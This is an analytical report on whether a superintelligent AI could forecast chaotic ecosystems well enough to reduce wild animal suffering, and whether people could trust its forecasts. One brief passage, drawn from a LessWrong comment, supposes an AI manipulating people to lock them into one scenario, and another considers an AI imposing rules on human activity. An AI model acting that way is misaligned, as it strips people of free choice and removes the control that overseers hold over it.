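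Chaos was most common among the smallest organisms. The best method detected it in 81 percent of the records of floating algae, 77 percent for animal plankton, 43 percent for insects, 29 percent for bony fish, 18 percent for birds and 16 percent for mammals. So the most numerous kinds of animal, which mostly die young, are often harder to forecast. The records included no frogs or lizards. Among chaotic populations, λ was roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass. Forecast errors for one-kilogram birds would therefore grow about ten times more slowly than for one-milligram insects, which are a million times lighter, and the forecast horizon would be about ten times longer.

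The 34 percent figure may be too low or too high. In the simulations, the best method missed 29 percent of the chaotic cases and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the others as chaotic. Correcting for both errors would raise the share to about 45 percent, if the method makes the same mistakes on real animals. But nearly all the plankton records came from one place, and species that live together may share one pattern of chaos. Counted by place, 12 of 57 were chaotic, or 21 percent. Either way, chaos is common but not universal, and many populations of birds and mammals may have no prediction horizon of this kind.

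Populations can fluctuate chaotically even without a food web. Werner, Pietsch and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems*, found chaos in laboratory populations of a single-celled organism kept without predators or prey. Simplifying an ecosystem by removing its predators therefore would not guarantee that the remaining populations became predictable.

### What ecologists can forecast

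Ecologists increasingly make forecasts and check them against what happens. Weather forecasters have standard rules for deciding when a forecast stops being useful, but according to *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024), ecologists rarely report such a limit. The paper proposes three ways to calculate one.

The potential limit is how long a model's own simulations stay close to each other, assuming the model is perfect. The relative limit is the time at which the model does no better than a simple benchmark, such as the long-run average for that date. This is usually what people mean by a prediction horizon. The absolute limit is the time at which the error exceeds what the user can accept, which depends on the purpose. A temperature forecast that is two degrees off may be good enough for choosing a coat but useless to a farmer worried about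 frost.

Wesselkamp and colleagues applied the three limits to a population model, a forest model and a machine-learning model of the land surface. They treat the potential limit as an upper bound and performance against real observations as a lower one. The gap between them roughly measures how much a better forecaster, such as a superintelligence, could improve predictions. Where the potential limit is short, a superintelligence would add little unless it found a better model of the ecosystem.

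Machine learning has improved forecasts of rivers and weather, and ecologists now use it for populations and land surfaces. On data from a long plankton experiment, correcting a model with new counts as it ran let it predict further ahead. Neither approach has produced detailed forecasts of whole ecosystems decades ahead.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Ecosystems depend on the weather, the chaotic system that people have worked hardest to predict. Meteorologists have usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. There may be a hard limit because errors about small features of the atmosphere, such as a single cloud, seem to grow much faster than errors about large ones. The horizon formula doesn't account for this, so it implies that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. Suppose instead that halving the error adds 8 days to a forecast, halving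 it again adds 4, and the next halvings add 2 and 1. If this pattern continued, the gains would never total more than 16 days, however precise the measurements became.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting state until its forecast matched the weather that was later recorded. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error than ordinary ones on average, and 77 percent less in the worst case. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts kept useful skill for about 27.5 days.

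Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist. In the longest runs, the model had only about 1.6 percent as many adjustable starting values as numbers to match, which suggests that it did not have enough freedom to fit just any outcome.

A better objection is that the adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the measured weather. When the researchers fed the same starting states into Pangu-Weather, a differently built model, the four-day forecast error fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal settings. The forecasts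 improved by a similar amount, so a close fit can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10, which suggests that much of the original correction was specific to GraphCast.

Small errors may also grow more slowly in the models than in the real atmosphere. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If that growth limits real forecasts, a model without it will make the weather seem predictable for longer than it is. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts followed the real atmosphere for a month, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.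 Their results make it less certain that two weeks is a fixed limit on weather forecasts, but they don't establish a tested alternative.

Even a 30-day weather forecast would be short compared with the time over which ecosystems change. The number of frogs in a pond ten years from now may depend on which summers are dry, and an intelligence that could forecast the weather only a month ahead could not predict which ones will be.

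### Pinball and the limits of superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. They define superintelligence much as this report does, with unlimited thinking power but bound by physical law. They argue that chaos limits what such a mind could predict. More thinking would not remove the uncertainty from heat and quantum effects, and chaos can enlarge that uncertainty until it affects things people can see.

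*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised pinball machine, in which a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the disks are at least 5 centimetres apart. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected spot, it leaves at a different angle, and the error grows as it travels to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to about 2.4 centimetres, which is larger than the radius of a disk, so no one can then predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

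A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces. No intelligence could predict more than 12, because quantum physics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more precise.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, mostly accepted the calculation but disputed its implications. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter pointed out that a mind can be far from omniscient and still far above human ability. He imagined an AI equal to 10 trillion unusually clever people thinking at 100 times normal speed, which could not forecast next year's weather but would far outperform human scientists.

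Another commenter wrote that a good planner would produce "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Heninger explains that expert pinball players already do this by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. He takes this as evidence that skill helps only where the world is predictable, while his critics take it as evidence that chaos doesn't limit players to low scores.

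The critics are right about the score. Heninger concludes that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to perform consistently well, but his calculation rules out only plans that depend on the unpredictable part. The question for an intervener is whether nature has anything like those ramps. Ridding deer of warble flies might be one, since a deer without larvae under its skin is spared that pain whether the herd is large or small that year. But the herd may grow as a result, so even this plan requires a forecast of the herd's usual size.

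Some commenters went further and argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because tiny pushes have large effects. Others replied that this works only while the controller keeps measuring and pushing. Steering by constant correction is different from choosing a plan that needs no correction.

### Forecasting averages

Forecasting what a system will usually do is often much easier than forecasting its path. In ten years' time, July in Paris will probably be warmer than January, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can reliably predict the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence could do it better.

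A simplified pond shows how this applies to wild animals. Suppose the pond holds at most 1,000 adult frogs, which breed once and then die. Each frog leaves 400 eggs, and in an almost empty pond 1 percent of the eggs survive to adulthood. Survival falls linearly as the number of adults rises, reaching zero at 1,000. If x is the number of adults as a share of 1,000, next year's share is 400 × 0.01 × x(1 − x), or 4x(1 − x). Biologists have known since the 1970s that an equation this simple can produce chaos. A starting error of one part in a million doubles each year on average and makes the forecast useless after about 20 years.

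Yet from almost any starting point, the long-run average is half of the maximum, or 500 adults. They lay an average of 200,000 eggs a year, and 199,500 of those never become adults. Suppose an edit halves the number of eggs per frog to 200. The equation becomes 2x(1 − x), and the population stops fluctuating chaotically and settles at 500 adults. The frogs then lay 100,000 eggs a year, of which 99,500 never become adults. So an intervener who could not predict the number of frogs alive in year 30 could still predict that the edit would roughly halve the number of early deaths.

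Reducing wild animal suffering may require predicting only averages of this kind, since neither Singer nor McMahan asked for a forecast of every death. The rule that the chance of success must exceed L/(G + L) also requires only a probability, which a forecaster can give without knowing the ecosystem's exact path. Discussing her plankton in Science 2.0's *Chaos in Food Webs*, Benincà similarly said that ecologists can at best indicate the boundaries within which species will fluctuate.

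Heninger and Johnson describe two exceptions. In non-stationary chaos, the averages themselves change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into one of several lasting patterns depending on how it starts, and each pattern has its own averages. In both cases, they argue, nobody can reliably predict even the statistics. Real ecosystems may have both problems, because of climate change and regime shifts. The pond result also depends on ordinary years, so its average would miss a rare drought that wipes out a less fertile population but not an unedited one.

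I suspect the hardest part for any forecaster is that an intervention changes the rules.

Weather forecasters can calculate average July weather because they have records of many Julys. No one has records of a lake whose fish carry a gene drive, so its averages have to come from a model of how the lake works or from trials in similar lakes. A superintelligence would probably be much better than people at building such models. In the pond, though, the answer depended on how crowding affects survival, which can only be learned by observation.

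### Missing measurements and human choices

Existing records are poorly suited to this work. Of the 172 records that Rogers, Johnson and Munch used, 109 contained one count a year. *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*, a laboratory study, notes that a short record can show whether errors grow, but a precise value for λ requires at least 10,000 time points, or 10,000 years of annual counts. For most wild animals, then, ecologists can at best say that a population is chaotic, without knowing how far ahead it can be predicted.

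An AI could shorten the wait by counting more often and by working out λ from the animals' biology, but it would first need instruments in the field. Following ten groups of organisms in 90 litres of water took more than six years of regular sampling, and a real lake is much larger and open to the weather. These records also contain only counts of organisms, and, as Katz argued, we can't tell from counts how well the animals live.

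Human behaviour is even harder to include in a prediction. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of it unpredictable in principle, although they say the question is partly unsolved. Ecologists usually handle emissions and other human choices with conditional forecasts. Wesselkamp and colleagues cite a standard definition of a forecast as "contingent on explicit scenarios", so a forecaster might describe the lake under high emissions and again under low ones. A superintelligence could do this for thousands of scenarios and look for interventions that help in nearly all of them, but it could not be sure it had thought of every technology people might invent.

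A superintelligent AI might also reduce the uncertainty by influencing what people do. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter objected that humans are easy to manipulate, regardless of how well they can be predicted. An AI that could hold people to one scenario would need to forecast only that scenario, but its forecast would be reliable because people had lost some of their freedom to choose otherwise.

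## Managing or replacing an ecosystem without a long forecast

An intervener that keeps monitoring an ecosystem and adjusting what it does may never need to forecast decades ahead. A driver can't predict every gust of wind between two cities, but stays on the road by watching it and turning the wheel. Engineers use the term feedback control for steering a system by measuring and correcting it often. Conservationists have a related practice, adaptive management, in which they treat each measure as a trial, monitor the results and adjust the next one. American officials set duck-hunting seasons partly this way, using regular counts of breeding ducks.

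### Correcting faster than errors grow

In feedback control, the intervener repeatedly measures the system, compares the result with a target and makes a correction. Suppose it wants to hold a herd at 1,000 deer by giving some of the does contraceptives. If it counts 1,100 deer, it treats more does the next season, without having to find out why there were 100 extra. If the count then falls to 1,040, it treats slightly fewer.

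In a chaotic population, the horizon formula gives the longest time the intervener can wait between corrections. At the rate of 0.057 a day that Benincà and colleagues measured in plankton, a 1 percent error grows to about 1.5 percent in a week, 5.5 percent in 30 days and 100 percent in 81 days. An intervener that brings the population back to within 1 percent of its target every week therefore needs only a rough forecast of the coming week, however many years the intervention lasts.

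The time between corrections includes every delay in measuring and responding. Suppose the intervener counts the plankton weekly, takes a week to process the samples, and uses a treatment that needs three weeks to work. A disturbance just after one count can then grow for 35 days before the treatment stops it, and a 1 percent error becomes more than 7 percent. Better measurement extends forecasts of a chaotic system only a little, but shortening these delays makes control much easier. A superintelligence with enough instruments and machinery could plausibly shorten most of them.

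The damage must also be reversible, because feedback control corrects mistakes only after they happen. An intervener can correct a herd that is 10 percent too large, but not the death of a species' last breeding pair. The return of wolves to Yellowstone, for example, did not restore the water table. Even when a population recovers, animals may have starved in the meantime, so the harm done before each correction has to be small compared with the benefit. The intervener also has to measure welfare, because a controller can hold the number of deer steady without tracking how the deer feel.

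### Damping chaos in bottles of flour

In *Chaos and population control of insect outbreaks*, Desharnais, Costantino and colleagues (2001) tested whether small corrections could reduce the fluctuations in a chaotic population. They counted the larvae, pupae and adults in cultures of flour beetles every two weeks. Larvae and adults eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae, so the number of insects at one stage strongly affects the numbers at the others. They made nine cultures chaotic by keeping the adult death rate at 96 percent per two weeks and controlling how many pupae became adults.

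The researchers used a mathematical model fitted to earlier cultures to work out when a population was most sensitive to small changes. If a culture held few larvae and adults but many pupae, a small difference could grow about fiftyfold by the next count. At other times, differences shrank. They therefore added three adults to three of the cultures, but only at counts with no more than 150 larvae and no more than three adults. In three other cultures, they added three adults at every count that did not meet this condition. They left the last three alone.

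The additions began after 132 weeks and continued for 78. *Nonlinear stochastic population dynamics* (Costantino, Desharnais and colleagues, 2005) reports that larval numbers swung much less in the cultures that received beetles at the sensitive moments. In cultures that received beetles more often but at other times, larval numbers kept swinging widely. When the team stopped adding beetles, the swings returned to their former size within the remaining 54 weeks, as the model had predicted.

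The model also shows why adding three beetles could matter so much. The share of pupae that became adults was e^(−0.35A), where A is the number of adults already present. About 70 of every 100 pupae matured when there was one adult in the bottle, compared with about 25 when there were four. Adding three adults at the right moment prevented a surge of new adults and the surge of eggs and larvae that would have followed. The researchers kept this up for a year and a half without having to know how many beetles there would be at the end.

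They needed a good model, though, and they had one species in a closed container where they could count every animal. Costantino and colleagues wrote that the method would work in the field only with a model accurate enough for prediction. They knew of nobody who had tried to change the dynamics of an abundant wild species with small perturbations.

Hilker and Westerhoff (2007), in *Preventing Extinction and Outbreaks in Chaotic Populations*, proposed a management method that needs less knowledge because it uses only past counts. A manager identifies from the record the population sizes that usually came just before a crash or an outbreak, and intervenes whenever the population enters one of these "alert zones". In a simulated beetle population, outbreaks made up 12 percent of the counts without intervention. With 100 past counts to learn from, the method halved that share on average, and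 with 1,000 it cut the share to about a third of its original level. In another simulated population, it reduced crashes by 40 percent with 25 past counts and by 82 percent with 100. Some of the field records that Rogers, Johnson and Munch analysed are already long enough for a rough version of this method.

These results come from simulations and were weaker when Hilker and Westerhoff added strong random disturbances. In simulations without any random disturbances, interventions that were too small sometimes made crashes more common. Still, the results weaken the assumption that an intervener must understand a population to improve it.

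### Vaccine baits against rabies

People already manage wild animals in similar ways, mostly to protect humans, pets and livestock. In 1978 Swiss researchers put out chicken heads containing a rabies vaccine for foxes to eat. Governments have since scattered vaccine baits over large parts of Europe and North America, and fox rabies has disappeared from most of western and central Europe. In the eastern United States, officials have dropped millions of baits a year to stop raccoons from carrying rabies westward. Faunalytics describes the ecological disruption from such campaigns as relatively mild.

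Vaccinating foxes against rabies works without a long forecast because it only has to bring the average number of foxes that each rabid fox infects below one. Suppose each rabid fox infects two others when no fox is immune. If 60 percent of the foxes are immune, each rabid fox infects 0.8 others on average, so 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and about 11 after ten rounds. Officials have to test enough foxes to learn what share are immune and drop more vaccine baits where the share is too low, but they don't have to predict how many foxes there will be or where they will go. They also have to keep vaccinating while rabies persists nearby, because new litters have no lasting immunity.

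### How the screwworm came back

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. A female can lay hundreds of eggs in an open wound, and an untreated infestation can kill the animal. American officials fought the fly by breeding it in huge numbers, sterilising the flies and releasing them over infested areas. A wild female that mates with a sterile male produces no viable young.

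Suppose a wild population of a million flies would otherwise grow fivefold each generation, and officials release nine million sterile flies per generation. Only one mating in ten is then fertile, so the next generation has 500,000 flies. Because the sterile flies now outnumber the wild ones by 18 to one, the following generations number about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, then none. In this example, the wild population shrinks whenever there are more than four sterile flies for each wild one, and grows when there are fewer. Officials need to keep the ratio high enough, and can use traps and reports of infested animals to check whether the population is shrinking.

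The method removed the fly from the United States in 1966, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). The fly returned, and The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* reports 95,000 cases in the country in 1972. Officials eventually extended the campaign through Mexico and Central America and maintained a barrier of sterile flies in Panama to keep the parasite from moving north again.

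Cases in Panama surged in 2023, and the fly spread north. By 12 December 2025, authorities had reported more than 140,000 animal cases and more than 1,000 human cases in Central America and Mexico, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *New World Screwworm Current Status*. The response seemed to be working for a while. In November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2025) announced considerable progress and had found no flies in American animals or traps. Mexico's active cases then fell from 1,145 to 492 in four weeks, according to The Cattle Site's *Mexico reports sharp drop in screwworm cases* (2026). But by early December 2026 Mexico had more than 1,500 active cases, and the fly was back in the United States.

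The first American case of the outbreak was a calf in South Texas, in June 2026. Officials confirmed only four new cases in August and three in September. In Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), the entomologist Sonja Swiger attributes this lull to weather that was too hot and dry for the flies. By 29 November the total had reached 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them confirmed in November. Case counts alone would have suggested that the releases were working in August and September.

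The shortage of sterile flies made things worse. Factories in Panama and Mexico produce an estimated 200 million a week, too few for the area now infested. The USDA moved some releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico, and inspectors then found more cases in South Texas. A new factory in Texas, estimated to cost $600 million, should open in April 2027. Sözcü's *Büyükbaş hayvanlar için haftada 300 milyon sinek üretecekler* gives its output as 100 million flies a week at first and 300 million at full capacity. A Texas animal health official told Marfa Public Radio she hoped to have enough flies by about November 2027.

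Cases nearly tripled between October and November, while the extra flies are months away, so the problem is now growing faster than officials can respond. A superintelligence might have avoided this by keeping spare factories ready and noticing the surge in Panama sooner. It would not have needed a better theory of screwworm ecology, since officials had known for decades how to eradicate the fly.

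The programme also shows how little people monitor wild animals. Most of the American cases are in livestock and pets, and KEDT mentions only two in wild animals, both elk. Ranchers inspect their cattle, but few people look for maggots on wild deer, so the true number of infested wild animals could be much higher.

### Managing all of nature

All this effort targets a single species of fly. Reducing wild animal suffering in general would mean managing thousands of species at once, in places where no ranchers monitor the animals. Curtin (2026), in an abstract for a philosophy conference, writes that this would require governing all animal populations on Earth for generations, using powerful biological and surveillance technologies.

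The surveillance could follow a sample of animals instead of all of them. A random sample of about 10,000 is enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, what share of a population is starving, whether the population numbers a million or a billion. But each population needs its own sample, repeated often. If there were a million populations to manage, each round would involve ten billion animals. The sensors would have to detect suffering as well as presence, and for many species nobody knows how to do that.

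The intervener would also need a treatment for each problem. People have developed sterile flies for one parasite and baits for one virus, and each took years of work on one species. Biotechnology that could produce such tools quickly for thousands of species could produce harmful ones just as easily.

Management of this kind would probably have to be permanent. Beetle numbers went back to their old swings once the additions stopped, and the screwworm returned through a barrier that had held for years. Gene drives might in theory make some changes last without further help. Otherwise, animals could come to depend on the intervener. It could bring water to the less fertile frogs' pond during a drought, but if it left, the next severe drought might wipe them out. An intervener that could not promise to continue might therefore do better not to intervene at all.

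People also contribute to the screwworm's spread. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization lists increased animal movement and illegal livestock trade among the causes, and Texas has responded by restricting what its residents do as well as fighting the flies. Texas Border Business' *Dog Among Latest New World Screwworm Detections in Hidalgo County* reports that the state made the whole county an infested zone, so nobody may take a warm-blooded animal out of it without an inspection and a permit. People who break the rule face fines or prosecution. In late November, movement restrictions covered parts of 45 Texas counties.

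An intervener could leave people free and correct the results of what they do if it could act before the damage spread. Otherwise, it would have to restrict trade, travel, farming or the use of new technologies. To remove all uncertainty about human choices, it would have to decide what people may do almost everywhere, since almost every human activity affects some habitat. An AI that imposed such rules would raise much harder questions of political legitimacy than officials who restrict Texans, because Texans can vote those officials out.

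### Why drastic measures might pass the test first

An easier way to make an ecosystem predictable is to simplify or remove it. A forest with 1,000 species has 499,500 pairs of species that might affect one another, while a field with ten species has 45. A place with no animals has no wild animal suffering, and predicting that requires no knowledge of the weather or the place's starting state. So if an intervener must be confident of the outcome before it acts, it might reach that confidence about destroying a habitat sooner than about improving it.

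The ecological objection offers little protection against the destruction of ecosystems. According to a 2025 article in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*, Delon and Purves's argument leaves interventionists ambivalent about destroying them. If nobody can tell whether a large change to an ecosystem would raise or lower suffering, nobody can tell whether destroying it would either. A sentientist then has little reason to object besides the effects on people.

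Under the rule for weighing gains against losses, an intervener's choice might change as it becomes more competent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a gentle edit to a forest's animals would gain 100 if it worked and lose 300 if it failed. Emptying the forest would gain 60 if most of the lives in it are bad, and lose 60 if most are good or the plan goes wrong. The chances of success below are invented.

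| Intervener | Chance the edit works | Average result of editing | Chance emptying works | Average result of emptying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not very competent | 50% | −100 | 40% | −12 |
| More competent | 70% | −20 | 65% | +18 |
| Extremely competent | 95% | +80 | 70% | +24 |

The least competent intervener should neither edit the forest nor empty it, while the most competent should edit it. For those in between, emptying the forest is the only option with a positive result, so anyone who accepts the conditional claim and judges by suffering alone would seem to favour destruction. The chance that emptying works never rises above 70 percent in the table because a better understanding of ecosystems does not remove the doubt about whether the animals' lives are bad. Someone who thought most wild lives were good would put the figure below 50 percent, and the argument for emptying would then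 fail at every level of competence.

An intervener in the middle row also has a strong reason to wait if it expects to improve. If the results in the table are yearly, emptying the forest now would bring 18 a year, while waiting ten years and then editing would bring 80 a year from then on. Waiting would have the higher total after about 13 years. This is Katz's case against irreversible changes. It is much weaker if the intervener expects to stay in the middle row, for example because chaos makes the forest impossible to edit safely. It is also weaker if the intervener could store the animals' DNA and restock the forest.

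A simplified habitat is not always predictable or low in suffering either. Werner and colleagues found that even a single species can fluctuate chaotically. Johannsen, in *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, points out that r-strategists are often adaptable generalists, and that habitat destruction sometimes increases generalist populations. Paving a meadow, for example, may reduce the number of species but increase the number of rats. Johannsen thinks that only destruction that greatly reduces plant growth and the total mass of living things, such as turning land into desert, reliably reduces the numbers of such animals.

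An empty habitat might not stay empty. The screwworm got through gaps in a barrier, and animals would move into any cleared land where plants could grow. Turning a region into desert could also change the rainfall and harm people and animals elsewhere, and those effects would be as hard to forecast as the ones the intervener was trying to avoid. The prediction of zero suffering holds only inside the boundary. On the scale of a planet, a sentientist would also have to count the humans who depend on forests and soils.

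Curtin argues that interventionists, however competent, must eventually aim to destroy ecosystems and wild populations, and that their goal is really a world of humans or posthumans rather than a garden of Eden full of happy animals. His argument uses population ethics, the study of how to compare possible populations. One way to reach his conclusion is to ask which beings, of any species, should exist if we want the lives lived to be as good as possible. The food and space that support 10,000 mice could support some people instead, and if the people's lives would contain more value, then on this view they should replace the mice. This step treats possible beings as replacements for actual ones. Many interventionists would reject it because they care about helping the animals that will exist anyway, so Curtin's claim that they "must" aim at destruction seems too strong.

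### Johannsen's case against habitat destruction

Johannsen favours intervention but argues on moderate deontological grounds that deliberately destroying habitats is unjustified. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing, can be wrong even when they lead to the best results. Moderate deontologists make exceptions when enough is at stake, and on Johannsen's version, causing harm is justified when it is necessary to secure far greater benefits. Destroying a habitat would kill adult animals whose lives are probably worth living, and he thinks that preventing bad lives in the future does not justify killing them.

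Johannsen's reply therefore depends on the adults' lives being worth living. He argues that adults have learned to handle the dangers around them and to cope with recurring pains. He distinguishes suffering, which is pain that greatly bothers an animal, from "mere pain", which doesn't. The philosopher Bob Fischer, commenting on Johannsen's book, doubted that the good outweighs the bad even for adults, because pain counts for more than pleasure and because people stop noticing how often they are uncomfortable. Johannsen answers that discomforts people don't notice are mere pain. That is plausible for a person with a slight headache, but it is a guess about an adult lizard full of parasites. If the adults' lives are not worth living, killing them may not wrong them.

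Johannsen also needs the threshold for justified killing to be high. In his book, he supposed for illustration that saving ten billion people would justify killing one, and he now grants Fischer that the true number is lower. How much lower matters a great deal. In the pond where each pair of frogs leaves 1,998 young that die early, killing one adult would prevent about 1,000 early deaths in every later generation. The total would pass a threshold of 1,000 bad lives by the second generation, but would take about ten million generations to reach ten billion. Johannsen accepts that enough animals may be born in future to meet the threshold.

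For that reason, he relies mainly on the claim that killing is unnecessary. He proposes using gene drives to spread "genetic painkillers" through r-strategist populations, dulling the suffering of the young during their first few weeks. The young would still feel pain and avoid harm, but the pain would bother them less. He expects no effect on predators, because the same number of young would be born and die as before. Researchers have already bred mice with reduced suffering in the laboratory, and he thinks developing the same for wild animals shouldn't take much testing.

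This is optimistic, because the results in mice do not show that such a trait could switch off after a few weeks or spread through wild fish and frogs. Young animals that mind pain less might also take more risks, and any change in how many survive would affect their predators. Delon worries that the painkillers might impair an animal's capacity to act on its own preferences. Johannsen would deal with this by giving painkillers only to r-strategist young, which are unlikely to live long enough to become competent.

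The painkillers also support his last premise, that the harms prevented have to be comparable to killing. He argues that preventing headaches does not justify killing someone, however many headaches there are. Once the young feel only mere pain, their short lives are like headaches, and preventing them can't justify killing an adult. But he finds it intuitive that preventing a life that is bad because of suffering is comparable to killing. If the painkillers fail, he loses both this premise and the claim that killing is unnecessary.

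Johannsen's reply is therefore strongest against an extremely competent intervener, which could develop genetic painkillers and be confident about their effects. It is much weaker against the intermediate intervener in the table, which can empty a forest but cannot foresee what a genetic edit would do. He could still say that killing is unnecessary if a better method is coming, but he would have to accept all the deaths in the meantime, and the answer fails if no better method arrives.

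An intervener could empty a habitat without killing the animals that live there. Officials eradicated the screwworm from whole countries by preventing births, and an intervener with similar tools for other species could let the present generation live out its life without producing young. Predators would starve as their prey disappeared, unless the intervener fed them or made them infertile first. If it did, a moderate deontologist who objects to destroying an ecosystem because it kills animals would need another reason to object.

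## Whether people could rely on the AI's forecast

Suppose a superintelligence solves these problems for one pond. It designs a genetic edit for the frogs and knows that the edit will reduce suffering there for centuries. The people who must approve the edit can read the AI's forecast but can't repeat the work behind it, so they don't know that the AI is right. This gives them a second form of the ecological objection. They might reasonably refuse because they lack confidence in the forecaster.

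How confident someone should be depends on their evidence. A villager who has crossed a rope bridge every day for years has good reason to believe it will hold, but a stranger who hears this from him has good reason only if she can tell that he is honest and knows the bridge. Similarly, people could be right to refuse the edit on the evidence they have, even if the AI is right to believe that it would help.

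The conditional claim doesn't specify whose confidence counts. Delon and Purves write that an intervention is justified only if "we are sufficiently confident" that it won't make matters worse. By "we" they mean human beings, who were then the only ones able to intervene. If the AI decides alone, its own confidence is enough, but if people make the decision, they need to be sufficiently confident themselves.

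People's confidence in the plan depends mostly on how far they trust the AI. Let r be the chance that the AI is honest and competent, p the chance of success it reports, and q the chance of success if it is dishonest or mistaken. People should then put the chance of success at rp + (1 − r)q. If the AI reports 99 percent, and a dishonest or mistaken AI's plan would work only 10 percent of the time, people who are 60 percent sure the AI is honest and competent should put the chance of success at about 63 percent. To reach the 75 percent threshold from the earlier example, they would have to be 73 percent sure of the AI. If the AI studied the pond further and reported 99.99 percent, they would still have to be 72 percent sure. Beyond a certain point, improving the AI's knowledge adds almost nothing to the confidence people should have in the plan.

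### A record of correct forecasts

One way to build trust is to ask the AI for forecasts and see whether they come true. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a small test of this kind by OpenAI. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model could not have looked up, and asked it to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. But a forecaster who is wrong 13 percent of the time would still get 21 yes-or-no forecasts in a row right about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out an error rate of 1 percent with the same confidence would take 299 correct forecasts in a row.

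An AI could make thousands of ecological forecasts within a few years, so the number of forecasts is a smaller problem than how far ahead they reach. Suppose one model of the pond predicts that the edited frogs will thrive permanently, while another predicts that the edit will slowly weaken their resistance to a disease and they will die out in year 60. If both models give the same counts until then, 40 years of correct forecasts provide no reason to prefer either. Delon and Purves think that a timescale of centuries "starkly diminishes" the prospect of reliable prediction. A perfect record on unedited ponds would also be weak evidence that the AI could predict edited ones, which nobody has yet observed.

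Short records can sometimes support long forecasts. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and people trust them because the laws that governed the last eclipse will govern the next. People can be less sure that an ecosystem will keep behaving as it has, because climates change and species evolve. But with feedback control, the AI only needs to forecast as far as the next correction. If it can stop or adjust its treatment every season, a good record of seasonal forecasts is the right kind of evidence. That record would not justify releasing a gene drive that nobody could recall.

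### Trials on islands

People could approve the plan in stages, as adaptive management recommends, starting where a mistake would have only small effects. Delon and Purves doubt that small trials could solve the larger problem. They imagine an experiment on rodents living on a sky island, a mountain habitat surrounded by very different lowland. The rodents' isolation keeps the ecological risk low, but it also means the trial would do little about a global problem. If similar islands were connected, they argue, the original uncertainty would return.

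It is doubtful that a gene drive trial could be kept isolated. Delon and Purves cite 2017 studies that emphasise how invasive small experimental releases could be. A drive that escaped from a trial could spread through the wild population before anyone had approved the full plan.

A superintelligence could design better trials than ecologists, who can rarely run controlled ones today. It might enclose 200 ponds, edit the frogs in 100 chosen at random and compare the two groups. Such a trial would still miss rare events. If a severe drought comes once a century on average, a five-year trial has a 95 percent chance of containing none, and using 200 neighbouring ponds hardly helps because they have the same weather. The AI could drain some ponds to imitate a drought, but it could only imitate dangers that someone has thought of.

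Delon and Purves accept that many small interventions might do good and might gradually make wild animal suffering more manageable in particular places. Successful trials could therefore give people reason to approve an intervention in another pond, and later in a valley. At each step, people would have to ask what the larger area contains that the smaller one did not.

### Checking the reasoning

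The AI could give people its argument to check instead of asking them to trust its forecast. Suppose the argument has a million steps, and reviewers check 300 of them at random without finding a fault. They can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the steps are faulty. But the argument could still contain almost 10,000 faults, and a single one could invalidate the conclusion.

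Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a fairly small program can check every step, however long the proof is. But the program checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If an argument assumes that tadpoles survive at a certain rate, someone still has to measure that rate in the pond.

The AI's reasoning may also be too unfamiliar for people to judge. The neural network that Benincà's team trained could forecast plankton a few days ahead, but nobody could derive an ecological law from its internal settings. A superintelligence might use concepts that people have no words for. It could summarize its reasoning in ordinary language, but readers would have to trust that the summary left out nothing important.

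People could also ask several AIs. If five AIs are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together only once in 100,000 cases. But if they all rely on the same faulty assumption in 5 percent of cases, they will be wrong together at least 5 percent of the time, no matter how many AIs people ask. Shared errors are likely if developers train their systems on much the same data, which for wild animals consist largely of short records of population size.

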